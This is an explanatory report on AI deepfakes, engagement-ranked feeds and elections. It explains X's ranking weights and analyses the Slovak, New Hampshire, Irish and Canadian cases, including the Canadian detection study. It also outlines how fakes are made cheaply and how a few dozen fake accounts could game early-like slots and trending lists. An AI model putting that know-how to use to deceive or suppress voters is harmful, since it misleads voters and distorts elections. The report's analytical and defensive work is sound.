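# AI deepfakes, ranked social media feeds and democratic elections

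## How fakes are made, how feeds rank posts, and what an effect on an election means

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence, that realistically depicts a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. The name comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos in which software had put actresses' faces onto other women's bodies. Politicians later became targets because there is so much footage of them and so many people have a reason to embarrass them. Deepfakes are a kind of synthetic media, which includes any image, sound, video or text that generative AI has made or substantially altered. Generative AI is software that produces new material after training on a large amount of existing material.

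Many voters see such material in social media feeds, along with the rest of their political news. An engagement-ranked feed first shows the posts the user is most likely to like, reply to, share or keep watching. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. The worry about elections is that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake, and a ranked feed may spread it to a large audience before any journalist has looked at it.

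Researchers disagree about how much the evidence supports this worry. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, report a survey of eight countries in which 84 per cent of people worried about the use of AI to create fake content. Simon and Altay themselves think politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections.

### How software makes a deepfake

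Voice cloning starts with a model that has learned speech in general from many thousands of hours of recordings. The operator supplies a short recording of the target, and the system extracts the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The operator then types a script, and the model generates speech that matches the script and the voice. The recording can be short because the model did nearly all its learning beforehand. Microsoft's VALL-E, described in January 2023, was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech and needed a three-second recording to imitate a new speaker.

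Early face replacement took hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person and often days of computing. One network learned to compress pictures of two people into a short numerical description of expression, head angle and lighting, and a separate network for each person learned to rebuild that person's face from the description. To make a fake, the operator gave the description of an actor's face to the network trained on a politician, which produced the politician's face with the actor's expression. Newer programs are trained once on a great many faces and then need only one photograph of the target. Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that spread widely in August 2024, replaces faces in live webcam video.

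Lip-sync software takes video of a real speech or interview and redraws the politician's mouth to match a cloned voice, leaving most of the face unchanged. These fakes are hard to spot because the room, the suit and the hand gestures are all genuine.

Text-to-video models can make a clip without any source footage. During training, the developer adds random noise to a huge number of captioned videos, and the model learns to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the user's written description. Many systems also accept a photograph as the first frame, which is the easiest way to put a particular person in the scene. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates speech and background sound along with the picture. The big commercial services block many requests that name politicians, but no company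 screens requests to a model running on the user's own computer.

By late 2025 Google was charging developers 15 cents a second for the faster version of Veo 3, so an eight-second clip with sound cost $1.20. ElevenLabs included instant voice cloning in a $5-a-month plan. A forger in 2026 could therefore make a fake for less than ten dollars, using a few seconds of audio, one press photograph and a prompt of a sentence or two. Finding an audience and a story that people would believe remained harder than making the fake.

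### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and jokes

A cheapfake is a misleading recording made without AI. In May 2019 a real video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook, slowed to about three-quarters of its original speed so that she seemed drunk. Old riot footage with a misleading new caption is also a cheapfake. Cheapfakes have an advantage over AI fakes because the footage is real, so a search for traces of AI will find nothing.

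Satire can use the same software as fraud. *Sassy Justice*, a 2020 web series by the creators of *South Park*, put Donald Trump's face on an invented local television reporter, and nobody was meant to believe it. But a ten-second clip from a sketch can mislead people if someone posts it without the context that showed it was a joke. Openly stylised images are even less deceptive than satire of this kind. In August 2024 Trump posted an AI picture of Kamala Harris, the opposing candidate, addressing a crowd under a hammer and sickle, which insulted her much as a newspaper cartoon would.

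Counts of "deepfakes" often combine these categories. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 items collected from social media between May and December 2024: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. The researchers started with 414 candidates from an academic database, fact-checkers and news alerts, and kept those that showed or referred to a political figure, a looser test than whether a viewer could mistake the item for a real recording. They also dropped 59 items that were no longer online, so the fakes that platforms removed fastest are probably missing. Almost three-quarters of the items were still images, so discussing the threat only in terms of video would leave out most of this sample.

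### How a ranked feed scores a post

When a user opens the app, software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform has assigned each action a weight. The score of a post is the sum of weight times probability:

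S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a repost 2. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like, 0.01 of a reply and 0.02 of a repost, so its score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.24. Post B has chances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, so its score is 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.60. The user is two and a half times as likely to like post A, but post B ranks higher because the user is five times as likely to reply to it and replies have the largest weight.

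The invented weights have the same proportions as those Social Media Today lists for X, formerly Twitter, which are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. X's weights are half the size, so A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.30. X first published its ranking code in March 2023, published a rebuilt system in January 2026, and released the current style of weights that August. The 2023 version favoured replies even more, with a weight of 13.5.

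X still builds its feed by gathering candidate posts and then scoring them, but the components have changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidates, about half from followed accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) puts the figure at about 1,700 for the 2025 code. X (2026) describes the newer feed as a mix of posts from followed accounts and posts retrieved from elsewhere, all ranked by a model derived from Grok, the company's chatbot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, counts a few thousand candidates, of which 50 are kept after scoring and 35 are shown.

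According to the blogger's walk-through, the weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, and the formula contains no tally of likes or reports. Press coverage often describes the weights instead as points per action, as if each reply on a post earned it five points. The difference matters most for the penalties. A predicted report carries a weight of −234. If the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report post B, B's score drops by 0.234, from 0.30 to 0.066, and B falls below A. If the predicted chance is zero, B stays above A. The feed will therefore tend to hide a fake about a candidate from people who would object to it and show it to people who already dislike the candidate.

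X then adjusts the sum. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, which would take B from 0.30 to 0.225, still ahead of A, which keeps its full 0.12. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score. Separate rules decide whether a post can appear at all. They are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow, so X can keep a doubtful post out of recommendations while the author's followers still see it.

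Whether feeds should reward replies is disputed. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, because it takes effort, and a like or repost as a reflex. In their collection of posts from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4 per cent on posts linking to high-credibility sites with the same total engagement. They object to adding the different kinds of engagement into one score, because enough likes can then make up for missing replies. When they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated changes, new weights did little or made things worse. It did help to hold a post back until the model predicted some replies or quotes, and this did not reduce engagement.

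A study of 715 American users points the other way. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of their activity, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but replying was how they engaged with posts that clashed with their own values, and the feed seemed to learn from it disproportionately. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and said that a change in July 2026 had reduced it by an order of magnitude. The change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since one measured the credibility of sources and the other the clash with a user's values. But a feed that promotes posts for drawing replies would presumably promote angry arguments too.

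These numbers go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 file changed soon after its release. On 20 October 2026 Tom's Guide reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The sum was still in the code in early December, when *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by a user called Mick, listed a like at 0.708 and a predicted tap on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Mick, who reads each release with an AI model, also found labels that remove reply points from posts that fish for replies. One switch for that feature is not in the public code, so the feature may not be on yet.

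### Amplification, early likes and trending lists

Algorithmic amplification is how much more often people see a post under a ranking system than under a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. If the chronological feed would have shown a post 1,000 times and the ranked feed shows it 3,000 times, the amplification is threefold. A chronological feed never shows a stranger's post unless someone the user follows has reposted it, so the baseline for recommended posts can be close to zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. Researchers therefore tend to compare whole groups of posts. The 715-user study compared each person's "For You" feed with their "Following" feed. It found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). A separate question is whether such differences change opinions.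 A randomised experiment on 4,965 X users, described by Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, found a shift in a conservative direction.

Early engagement matters because there is little other information for ranking a new post from a small account. X reserves a slot for such posts, around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. In August 2026 it was open to accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, on Mick's reading, the limit was 50,000 followers, the trial lasted for the post's first two hours or 200 views, and early likes decided which posts got the slot. The first like and the thirty-second each opened another way for the post to reach strangers. One person with a few dozen fake accounts can supply thirty-two likes in a minute if the platform's spam defences miss them. Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that act together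 while hiding who runs them or that they are connected.

A post's high position in a feed brings it more engagement, which helps keep it there. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments in which people preferred items near the top of a list, and people with more extreme views engaged more actively. As a result, rankings that rewarded engagement moved extreme items up the list for everyone.

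Trending lists are even easier to manipulate, because they generally favour topics with a sudden rise in posts over those with a high total. Suppose a hashtag about a local candidate normally draws 50 posts an hour and one about a football final draws 10,000. Five hundred accounts that each post once within the hour would raise the candidate's hashtag to 11 times its normal volume, but the football one by only 5 per cent. The candidate's hashtag then trends and attracts real users and reporters.

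### The routes to an effect on an election

Most people think of an effect on an election as changed votes, for example when a voter hears a fake confession of bribery and switches candidates. A fake can also change turnout, by disgusting a candidate's supporters so that they stay home or by bringing opponents out to vote. Simon and Altay add activism, meaning money and support at rallies.

A deepfake can also keep people from voting without changing their political opinions. For example, a cloned voice of an election official can give voters the wrong polling date. This is easier than persuasion because people aren't attached to a particular date, and few have a reason to doubt an official who announces one.

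A false impression of popularity works through the bandwagon effect, the tendency of people to move towards an option because it appears popular. AI-written comments, bought likes, or a hashtag that trends because five hundred accounts posted it can create that impression without a fake recording. Donors and journalists also look at such signals when they decide which candidates are serious.

Deepfakes can also damage trust. Once voters know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake, and the gain from doing so is known as the liar's dividend. Voters may also stop believing an election result because they think fakes decided it, even if fakes changed no votes. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI could itself lower people's trust in democracy. If so, warning the public about fakes could add to the problem.

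### How many votes a fake could move

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote for either candidate A or candidate B, 20 per cent of them see a fake about A, and 2 per cent of those who see it switch from A to B. That is 200,000 viewers and 4,000 switchers. A loses 4,000 votes and B gains 4,000, so the margin between them shifts by 8,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. Other assumptions, with the same 200,000 viewers, give smaller shifts:

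| What the viewers do | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| 2% switch from A to B | 8,000 votes (0.8 points) |
| 2% switch to B, and 1% switch to A in sympathy | 4,000 votes (0.4 points) |
| 2% would have voted for A and stay at home | 4,000 votes (0.4 points) |
| 0.1% switch from A to B | 400 votes (0.04 points) |

The 2 per cent is a share of everyone who sees the fake, including people who were never going to vote for A. If the feed shows it mostly to A's opponents, so that only one viewer in ten is a supporter, a fifth of those supporters would have to abandon A to produce the same 4,000. Views from people who already oppose A raise the view count but change hardly any votes.

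Even 2 per cent is high by the standards of political advertising. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. Nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman also found zero effect. An eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters produced small differences in turnout. Removing political ads from users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election had no detectable effect on their turnout or their feelings about the candidates.

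Voters can recognize an advertisement and discount it, though, whereas a fake that passes for a leaked recording seems to give them a new fact. The best reply in Simon and Altay's review is that, in research on fact-checking, corrections reliably change false beliefs but barely change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote, so a changed belief need not change a vote. This argument is strong for a presidential race, where voters know the candidates and most choose by party, but weaker for a local contest or a primary, where a recording may be the only thing a voter has heard about a candidate.

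### Why nobody can easily check afterwards

Even if the 0.8-point shift really happened, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect it, because such a poll measures the margin between two candidates only to within about 6 points either way. By the usual statistical standards, a pollster would need roughly 245,000 respondents in each of two polls to detect the change between them.

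Comparing people who saw a fake with people who didn't cannot isolate its effect, because the feed's ranking determined who saw it. Viewers will already differ from non-viewers in their politics. Fakes also appear alongside other political events. Postiglione and colleagues found that the spikes in their 2024 collection all fell between 14 and 20 August, around the time of the Democratic convention, with 50 items on 18 August alone. Any movement in the polls that week had many possible causes.

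Researchers can establish whether a fake changes support for a candidate by showing it to a random half of the participants in an experiment. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 9,800 people in each half, which is feasible, but detecting a drop of a tenth of a point takes nearly 4 million in each. Participants also watch because a researcher has asked them to, without friends' comments underneath or a week of news coverage afterwards, and an ethical researcher then tells them the clip was false.

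The platforms' logs would show which accounts saw a fake, but ballots are secret, so a researcher with the full logs could only compare exposure in each district with that district's result. A fake that spread nationally will have reached all the districts at once, leaving no unexposed district for comparison.

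## Fakes released just before polling day: Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

People who claim that a deepfake has already decided an election usually mean the Slovak parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. The vote came early because the governing coalition had collapsed in December 2022. Robert Fico, a former prime minister who had promised to stop military aid to Ukraine, led the populist party Smer. His main rival was Michal Šimečka of Progressive Slovakia, a liberal party that wanted the country to stay active in the EU and NATO.

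On Thursday 28 September, two days before the vote, Slovaks began sharing a video lasting two minutes and thirteen seconds. It showed only a photograph of Šimečka and one of Monika Tódová, a journalist who investigates corruption for the newspaper Denník N, while AI imitations of their voices discussed rigging the election. The International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe* includes a translated transcript, in which the fake Šimečka talks about buying votes in Roma settlements and the fake Tódová asks whether she will get her own reward by winning a raffle.

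The sound was so poor that whoever made the clip had added subtitles. Tódová laughed when she heard it, but she told The Dial for *How to Deepfake an Election* that she stopped when friends wrote that their university-educated colleagues believed it.

### How the Slovak clip spread

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the clip spread. Metadata preserved by the messaging app Telegram dates the file to shortly after ten that morning. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded the clip to his public Telegram channel, where it got about 13,000 views. At about three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two personal Facebook accounts, where it got roughly 50,000 more. Robert Barca, a fact-checker for the news agency AFP, put the total at over 100,000 views, plus 30,000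 from a single Instagram post. The clip also spread through TikTok, YouTube, WhatsApp and chain email, for which nobody has a count.

Marček's posts drew fewer than 5,000 interactions, mostly reshares (3,236). These passed the clip to people's friends, whose feeds then ranked it alongside other posts. Nobody has published figures on how much Facebook's ranking helped the clip spread.

Denník N called the clip a hoax at 15:58, less than an hour after Marček's first post, and the police issued a general warning about manipulated recordings at 16:41. AFP published its full analysis at 21:51. Facebook labelled the clip as false that day, but Marček's copy was still up in November. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted other copies after the Slovak media regulator alerted them, while Telegram left the clip online.

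Nobody has found out who made it or traced it back further than a private account called "Gabika Ha", from which Harabin had forwarded it. On the same morning Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of manipulating the Slovak election in favour of Šimečka's party. The International Press Institute presents the episode as part of Russia's information war. Daniel Milo, who then ran the Slovak interior ministry's centre for countering hybrid threats, saw similarities between the clip and Naryshkin's statement but said he could not prove a connection.

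The police made little more progress, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. At first they thought the recording was too unconvincing to investigate. After a prosecutor overruled them, they questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was, but they never interviewed Harabin. They gave up in October 2024, and the prosecutor then ordered a third investigation.

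### Whether the clip decided the Slovak election

Smer won with 22.94 per cent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia came second with 17.96 per cent, according to TASR's *Smer-SD Official Winner of General Election, State Commission Confirms*. A week later *The Times* ran the headline "Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?", and other commentators called the case the dawn of a new era. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) trace much of this reaction to the belief that Šimečka had been ahead and then lost.

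DW's *Slovakia elections* (2023) reported that two exit polls pointed to a Progressive Slovakia win. De Nadal and Jančárik think Fico's supporters, who tend to distrust pollsters, were less willing to answer them. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, in this case two days after the clip came out, so any effect of the clip would already be in their answers. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore a polling error and cannot be evidence that voters changed their minds on the Thursday or Friday.

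Polls from before the clip are better evidence, and they don't show a clear lead for Šimečka. Renner Institut's *Slovakia Parliamentary Elections 2023* (2023), dated the day the clip appeared, described Progressive Slovakia as getting closer to Smer every week, so Smer was in front. The ranges quoted on Russian state television on the eve of the vote were 18 to 25 per cent for Smer and 15 to 20 per cent for Progressive Slovakia, and both parties' results fall inside them. The clip could still have stopped a party that was catching up, but no poll can settle that because Slovak law forbids polling in the last 48 hours.

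The official result allows a rough test of the clip's effect. About three million people voted, so Fico's lead of 4.98 points was about 150,000 votes. For the clip to explain the whole lead, 75,000 people, or 2.5 per cent of voters, would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico. That is the minimum, because a direct switch shifts the margin more than any other change in a person's vote.

How plausible this is depends on how many voters heard the clip. If 30 per cent did, which is a generous assumption, 8 per cent of those listeners would have had to switch. If the listeners were a cross-section of voters, only a fifth of them supported Šimečka's party to begin with, so the party would have had to lose four in ten of its supporters who heard the clip.

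| Voters who heard the clip | Share of listeners who must have switched | Share of Šimečka's supporters among the listeners who must have switched |
|---|---|---|
| 902,000 (30%) | 8% | 41% |
| 301,000 (10%) | 25% | over 100%, so impossible |
| 130,000 (4%) | 58% | over 100%, so impossible |

The bottom row treats each of Barca's views as a different voter. The real audience was probably larger, because the clip also spread in private messages. But it was probably also less friendly to Šimečka than voters as a whole, because the clip spread through the accounts of pro-Kremlin politicians. These numbers make it very unlikely that the clip put Fico in first place.

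It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that a fake could have determined who governed by moving about 18,500 people towards one small party. Fico governed in coalition with Hlas and the nationalist SNS, and the three parties together had 79 of the 150 seats. SNS got 5.62 per cent of the vote, about 18,500 votes more than the 5 per cent needed to enter the Slovak parliament. Without SNS, the other two would have had about 73 seats and no majority. There is no evidence that this clip moved that many votes. Many other things in a national campaign must have done so, and any of them could also have determined who governed.

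De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's win by conditions that were in place long before September. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government. Websites and social media accounts had been pushing pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010, and many Slovaks felt an old attachment to Russia as a fellow Slavic nation. They were also tired of the war, and 69 per cent thought Ukrainian refugees got preferential treatment. These conditions make a large Smer vote unsurprising, but they don't measure the clip's effect, because they would have been the same whether it added a point to Fico's total or nothing.

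Low trust may also have made the fake more believable. CEDMO's polling found that 53 per cent of Slovaks thought the election could be manipulated, and Smer and another party, Republika, had campaigned on that theme. De Nadal and Jančárik therefore reject the argument that deepfakes are harmless because few people in rich countries consume misinformation. Slovakia is a low-trust country where much political material moves through private channels and politicians spread false stories. Fico said nothing about the clip, but Harabin and Marček shared it, and politicians who share a fake can claim they believed it was real.

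If the clip was meant to make people reject the result, it failed, at least in public. All the main parties accepted the outcome, including Republika, which had missed the threshold by a quarter of a point. The side that the clip accused of cheating had lost, so nobody had much reason to complain. If Šimečka had won narrowly, the recording might have been far more dangerous after the vote than before it.

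### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

Four months later an American political consultant, Steve Kramer, used a fake voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary on 23 January 2024. *Forfeiture Order* (2024), by the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, reconstructs the operation from emails, payment records and interviews. On the Saturday before the vote Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who used ElevenLabs to generate a recording of it in a copy of Joe Biden's voice. The magician sent back two versions within about 75 minutes, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

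The voice complained that Republicans were trying to get Democrats to vote in their primary, called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told people to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer also falsified the caller ID, using a number he had found in public election filings. It belonged to the household of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden in the same primary. Kramer said he wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to pick up.

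The phone company placed 9,581 calls on the Sunday evening, the last at 7:12 pm. The recording ended by inviting people to ring the falsified number if they wanted no more calls. By 9:11 the next morning the former chair had complained to the state attorney general's office. The White House confirmed that day that the voice was fake, and the national television networks covered the story. As a result, far more people probably heard about the fake than received a call.

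Biden was not on the ballot, because the Democratic Party had tried to move New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar. He still won, with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). If every call had kept a different Biden voter at home, the calls would have reduced his vote by about a ninth. The true loss must be much smaller, since many of the people called would not have voted anyway, and others would have missed or ignored the call.

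Nearly 318,000 people voted in the Republican primary, a record, and the Concord Monitor (2024) ranked the two parties' combined turnout fourth-highest in the state's history. These figures are weak evidence of the calls' effect, because the calls went to people likely to vote Democratic. The 2020 Democratic primary, in which 298,000 people voted, is not a fair comparison either, because it was a crowded contest with all the candidates on the ballot.

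Unlike the Slovak police, the American investigators identified the culprit, because a phone campaign leaves invoices and a chain of companies that carried the calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls and then doubling the total, CyberScoop reported. The offence was falsifying caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, which would have been just as illegal if he had used a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

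In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reported the defence's arguments that the primary was a straw poll the party had not sanctioned, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the recording never gave Biden's name. Kramer testified that he had meant to warn the country about AI, and told the Associated Press he would not pay the FCC's fine.

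Although the jury did not find that the fake was an election crime, Kramer lost a civil suit by default because he never appeared in court. A federal judge found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, a telephone consumer law and two state laws on political messages, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought the case with three voters. The judge awarded the voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from making such robocalls.

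### The fake news bulletin in Ireland

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. On the Tuesday evening before the vote, a Facebook page called "RTÉ News AI" posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. An AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly then confirmed it at a campaign event, where someone in the crowd called out "No, Catherine." A fake political correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president.

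Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, found the clip highly convincing apart from some glitches and sound that drifted out of sync with the picture. But the page described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", according to The Journal's fact-check. That disclaimer may not have helped much, because people see a shared video in their feed without opening the page it came from. Barry Scannell, an AI lawyer who advises the Irish government, wrote that he had looked for the story on other news sites before he thought to check the page. YouTube labelled the account's fakes as synthetic and Facebook did not, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*.

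Reported view counts for the fake Catherine Connolly video differ by about a factor of five. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, while The Journal reported 160,000 views. The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 views for all the account's fakes combined. The outlets may have checked at different times or counted different posts.

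The video stayed up for about 12 hours. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reported that Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught it "within minutes". Both can be true if staff spotted the video in minutes but getting it removed took hours. The commission could not order its removal because the government had not yet brought the commission's powers over online disinformation into force. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that staff used the platforms' own reporting channels instead. The Irish Times reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, took down the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company.

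This was quick by the standards of that campaign. EDMO Ireland, a group that monitors disinformation, flagged posts to the companies through a system they are committed to taking part in, but which does not oblige them to act on the flags. It found about 177 apparent breaches of the platforms' rules, and the companies seldom acted, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation*.

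Connolly's campaign called the video a fabrication, complained to the commission and asked people to report it and not share it. An opinion poll the week before had her on 38 per cent and Humphreys on 20, and she won with about 63 per cent of the valid vote. With that margin the fake cannot have changed who became president, though it could have lost her some votes.

### What a late release gains

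A fake released just before polling day leaves less time for a correction. Even so, in all three cases the first denial came within a day, and Slovak voters had more than 40 hours between Harabin's post and the opening of the polls. Getting the correction to the people who saw the fake is harder. Kőváry Sólymos searched Facebook's public pages, public groups and verified profiles and found 13 posts sharing the Slovak clip and 8 debunking it. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, said the damage is done in a few hours but the response takes days.

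Slovakia's silence period probably made this worse. The law restricts campaigning and election coverage for 48 hours so that people can make up their minds in peace. De Nadal and Jančárik call the rule a leftover from the era of legacy media. It could keep a television debate about the fake off the air, but it did not stop two former officials from posting the fake, or Facebook from showing it to their followers' friends. Candidates who obey the rule cannot respond, while people with private accounts and no reputation to protect can keep posting.

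Denník N, the police and AFP still published warnings during the silence period. A silence rule can help the victim, because broadcasters who cannot report that a clip is fake also cannot repeat what was in it. In New Hampshire and Ireland, the fakes became national news before polling day. Voters learned from the coverage that the recordings were false, but many people also heard about recordings they would otherwise never have come across.

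The content of a fake matters as much as its release date. Connolly could disprove the claim that she had withdrawn by turning up at her next campaign event, and the commission could say with complete authority that the vote was going ahead. Šimečka could only deny a private conversation, and a guilty politician would have denied it too. But a lie about when or whether to vote only has to be believed until the polls close, and it works on people who have already chosen a candidate. A smear released in the last two days has to sway people who are still undecided, and there may be few of them by then.

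Some governments, including South Korea's and Brazil's, have responded by banning deepfakes in election campaigns. It's hard to tell from these three cases how much harm such a ban would prevent, because nobody recorded which voters encountered the fakes and how they then voted. The cases also include only fakes that somebody exposed, so they leave out any that went undetected.

Ireland came closest to having the right data. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) surveyed the same 1,312 people three times. The second survey ran from 17 to 23 October, and the video appeared on the 21st. The published highlights show that some measures of trust in elections had fallen since November 2024, but they include no finding about the video. Even a direct question would have found few viewers. If each of the 160,000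 views came from a different registered voter, out of about 3.6 million, the panel would have contained about 58 viewers, or 11 on The Irish Times's count.

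## Counting AI fakes in the Canadian election of 2025

Canada voted on 28 April 2025, and Mark Carney's Liberals beat Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives. Exposed fakes are a poor guide to how common fakes are, so Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran detection software over every election image they could collect, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

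The images came from 187,778 posts made between 24 and 29 April, of which 121,168 were on X, 65,170 on Bluesky and 1,440 on Reddit. The Reddit sample was too small to support firm conclusions. For X, the researchers bought access to the company's data feed and kept posts containing terms such as "carney", "poilievre" or "#cdnpoli". They ran similar searches on Bluesky and chose a set of forums on Reddit. To limit spam on X, they dropped reposts and posts from accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

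The detector flagged 11,005 images, or 5.86 per cent. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, but the software is meant to detect any AI-made image. Many of the flagged non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays, so the 5.86 per cent includes many images that show no real person doing anything.

### How the detector worked and how often it erred

The detector is a neural network that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as AI-made. The team trained it on more than five million images. Most came from the collection described in *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), which contains three million real pictures and almost a million fakes. Livernoche and colleagues made the fakes by giving image generators the captions of real pictures. The real and fake pictures therefore show the same kinds of scene, so the network had to learn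 the traces that generators leave rather than which subjects people like to fake.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,220 images from the same Canadian posts, which they had checked by hand with reverse image searches and metadata. It correctly identified 99.2 per cent of the 1,057 real images and 77.9 per cent of the 163 fakes, wrongly flagging 8 real images and missing 36 fakes.

Even a small error rate on real images can inflate a count of fakes, because nearly all the images in an election are real. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 77.9 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of real images. It would flag 779 fakes and 4,950 real images, 5,729 in all. A researcher who counted every flagged image as fake would report a share of 5.7 per cent when the true share was 1 per cent, and 86 per cent of the flagged images would be real.

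With the Canadian detector's error rates, the same arithmetic gives a much more reassuring answer. If *p* is the true share of AI images, the flagged share is

0.0586 = 0.779*p* + 0.0076(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 6.6 per cent. That would be roughly 12,400 AI images, of which the detector missed about 2,700, while wrongly flagging about 1,300 real ones. The misses outweigh the false alarms, so Livernoche and colleagues are right to call their figure conservative. Eight errors is a small number to estimate a rate from, but even if the true rate were 1.5 per cent, about the highest the test allows, the answer would be 5.7 per cent.

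This all depends on the test images being typical. The team looked at over 2,000 randomly sampled images, so some 800 did not go into the test. If those were the hard cases, the real error rates are higher.

Another detector could have produced a very different headline figure. In the *OpenFake* comparison, one older detector labelled every genuine photograph as fake, and another mislabelled about half of them. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that every detector tested struggled with political deepfakes taken from social media, though paid tools did better than free ones. People are not a reliable check either. When Livernoche and colleagues showed 100 participants a mix of real and AI images, the participants mistook 28 per cent of the real ones for fakes and missed about half of the fakes made by Google's Imagen 3.

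### Who posted the AI images and who saw them

A language model read five recent posts by each author and classed the author as left-leaning, right-leaning or unknown. The detector flagged 9.2 per cent of images posted by right-leaning authors and 3.9 per cent of those posted by left-leaning authors. Much of the gap comes from where people post. About 94 per cent of the right-leaning posts were on X, where AI images were fairly common in every group, while more than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where they were rare. On X, the rates were 9.7 per cent for right-leaning authors and 6.5 per cent for left-leaning authors. On Bluesky, the rate was slightly lower for right-leaning authors.

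Another model sorted the flagged images by apparent purpose. It classed 49.4 per cent as either benign, such as satire and memes, or non-political. The rest attacked somebody, promoted a conspiracy theory or a party, spread hate, or imitated real news pictures. Livernoche and colleagues publish no error rate for this sorting, and telling a harsh joke from a defamatory picture is hard even for people.

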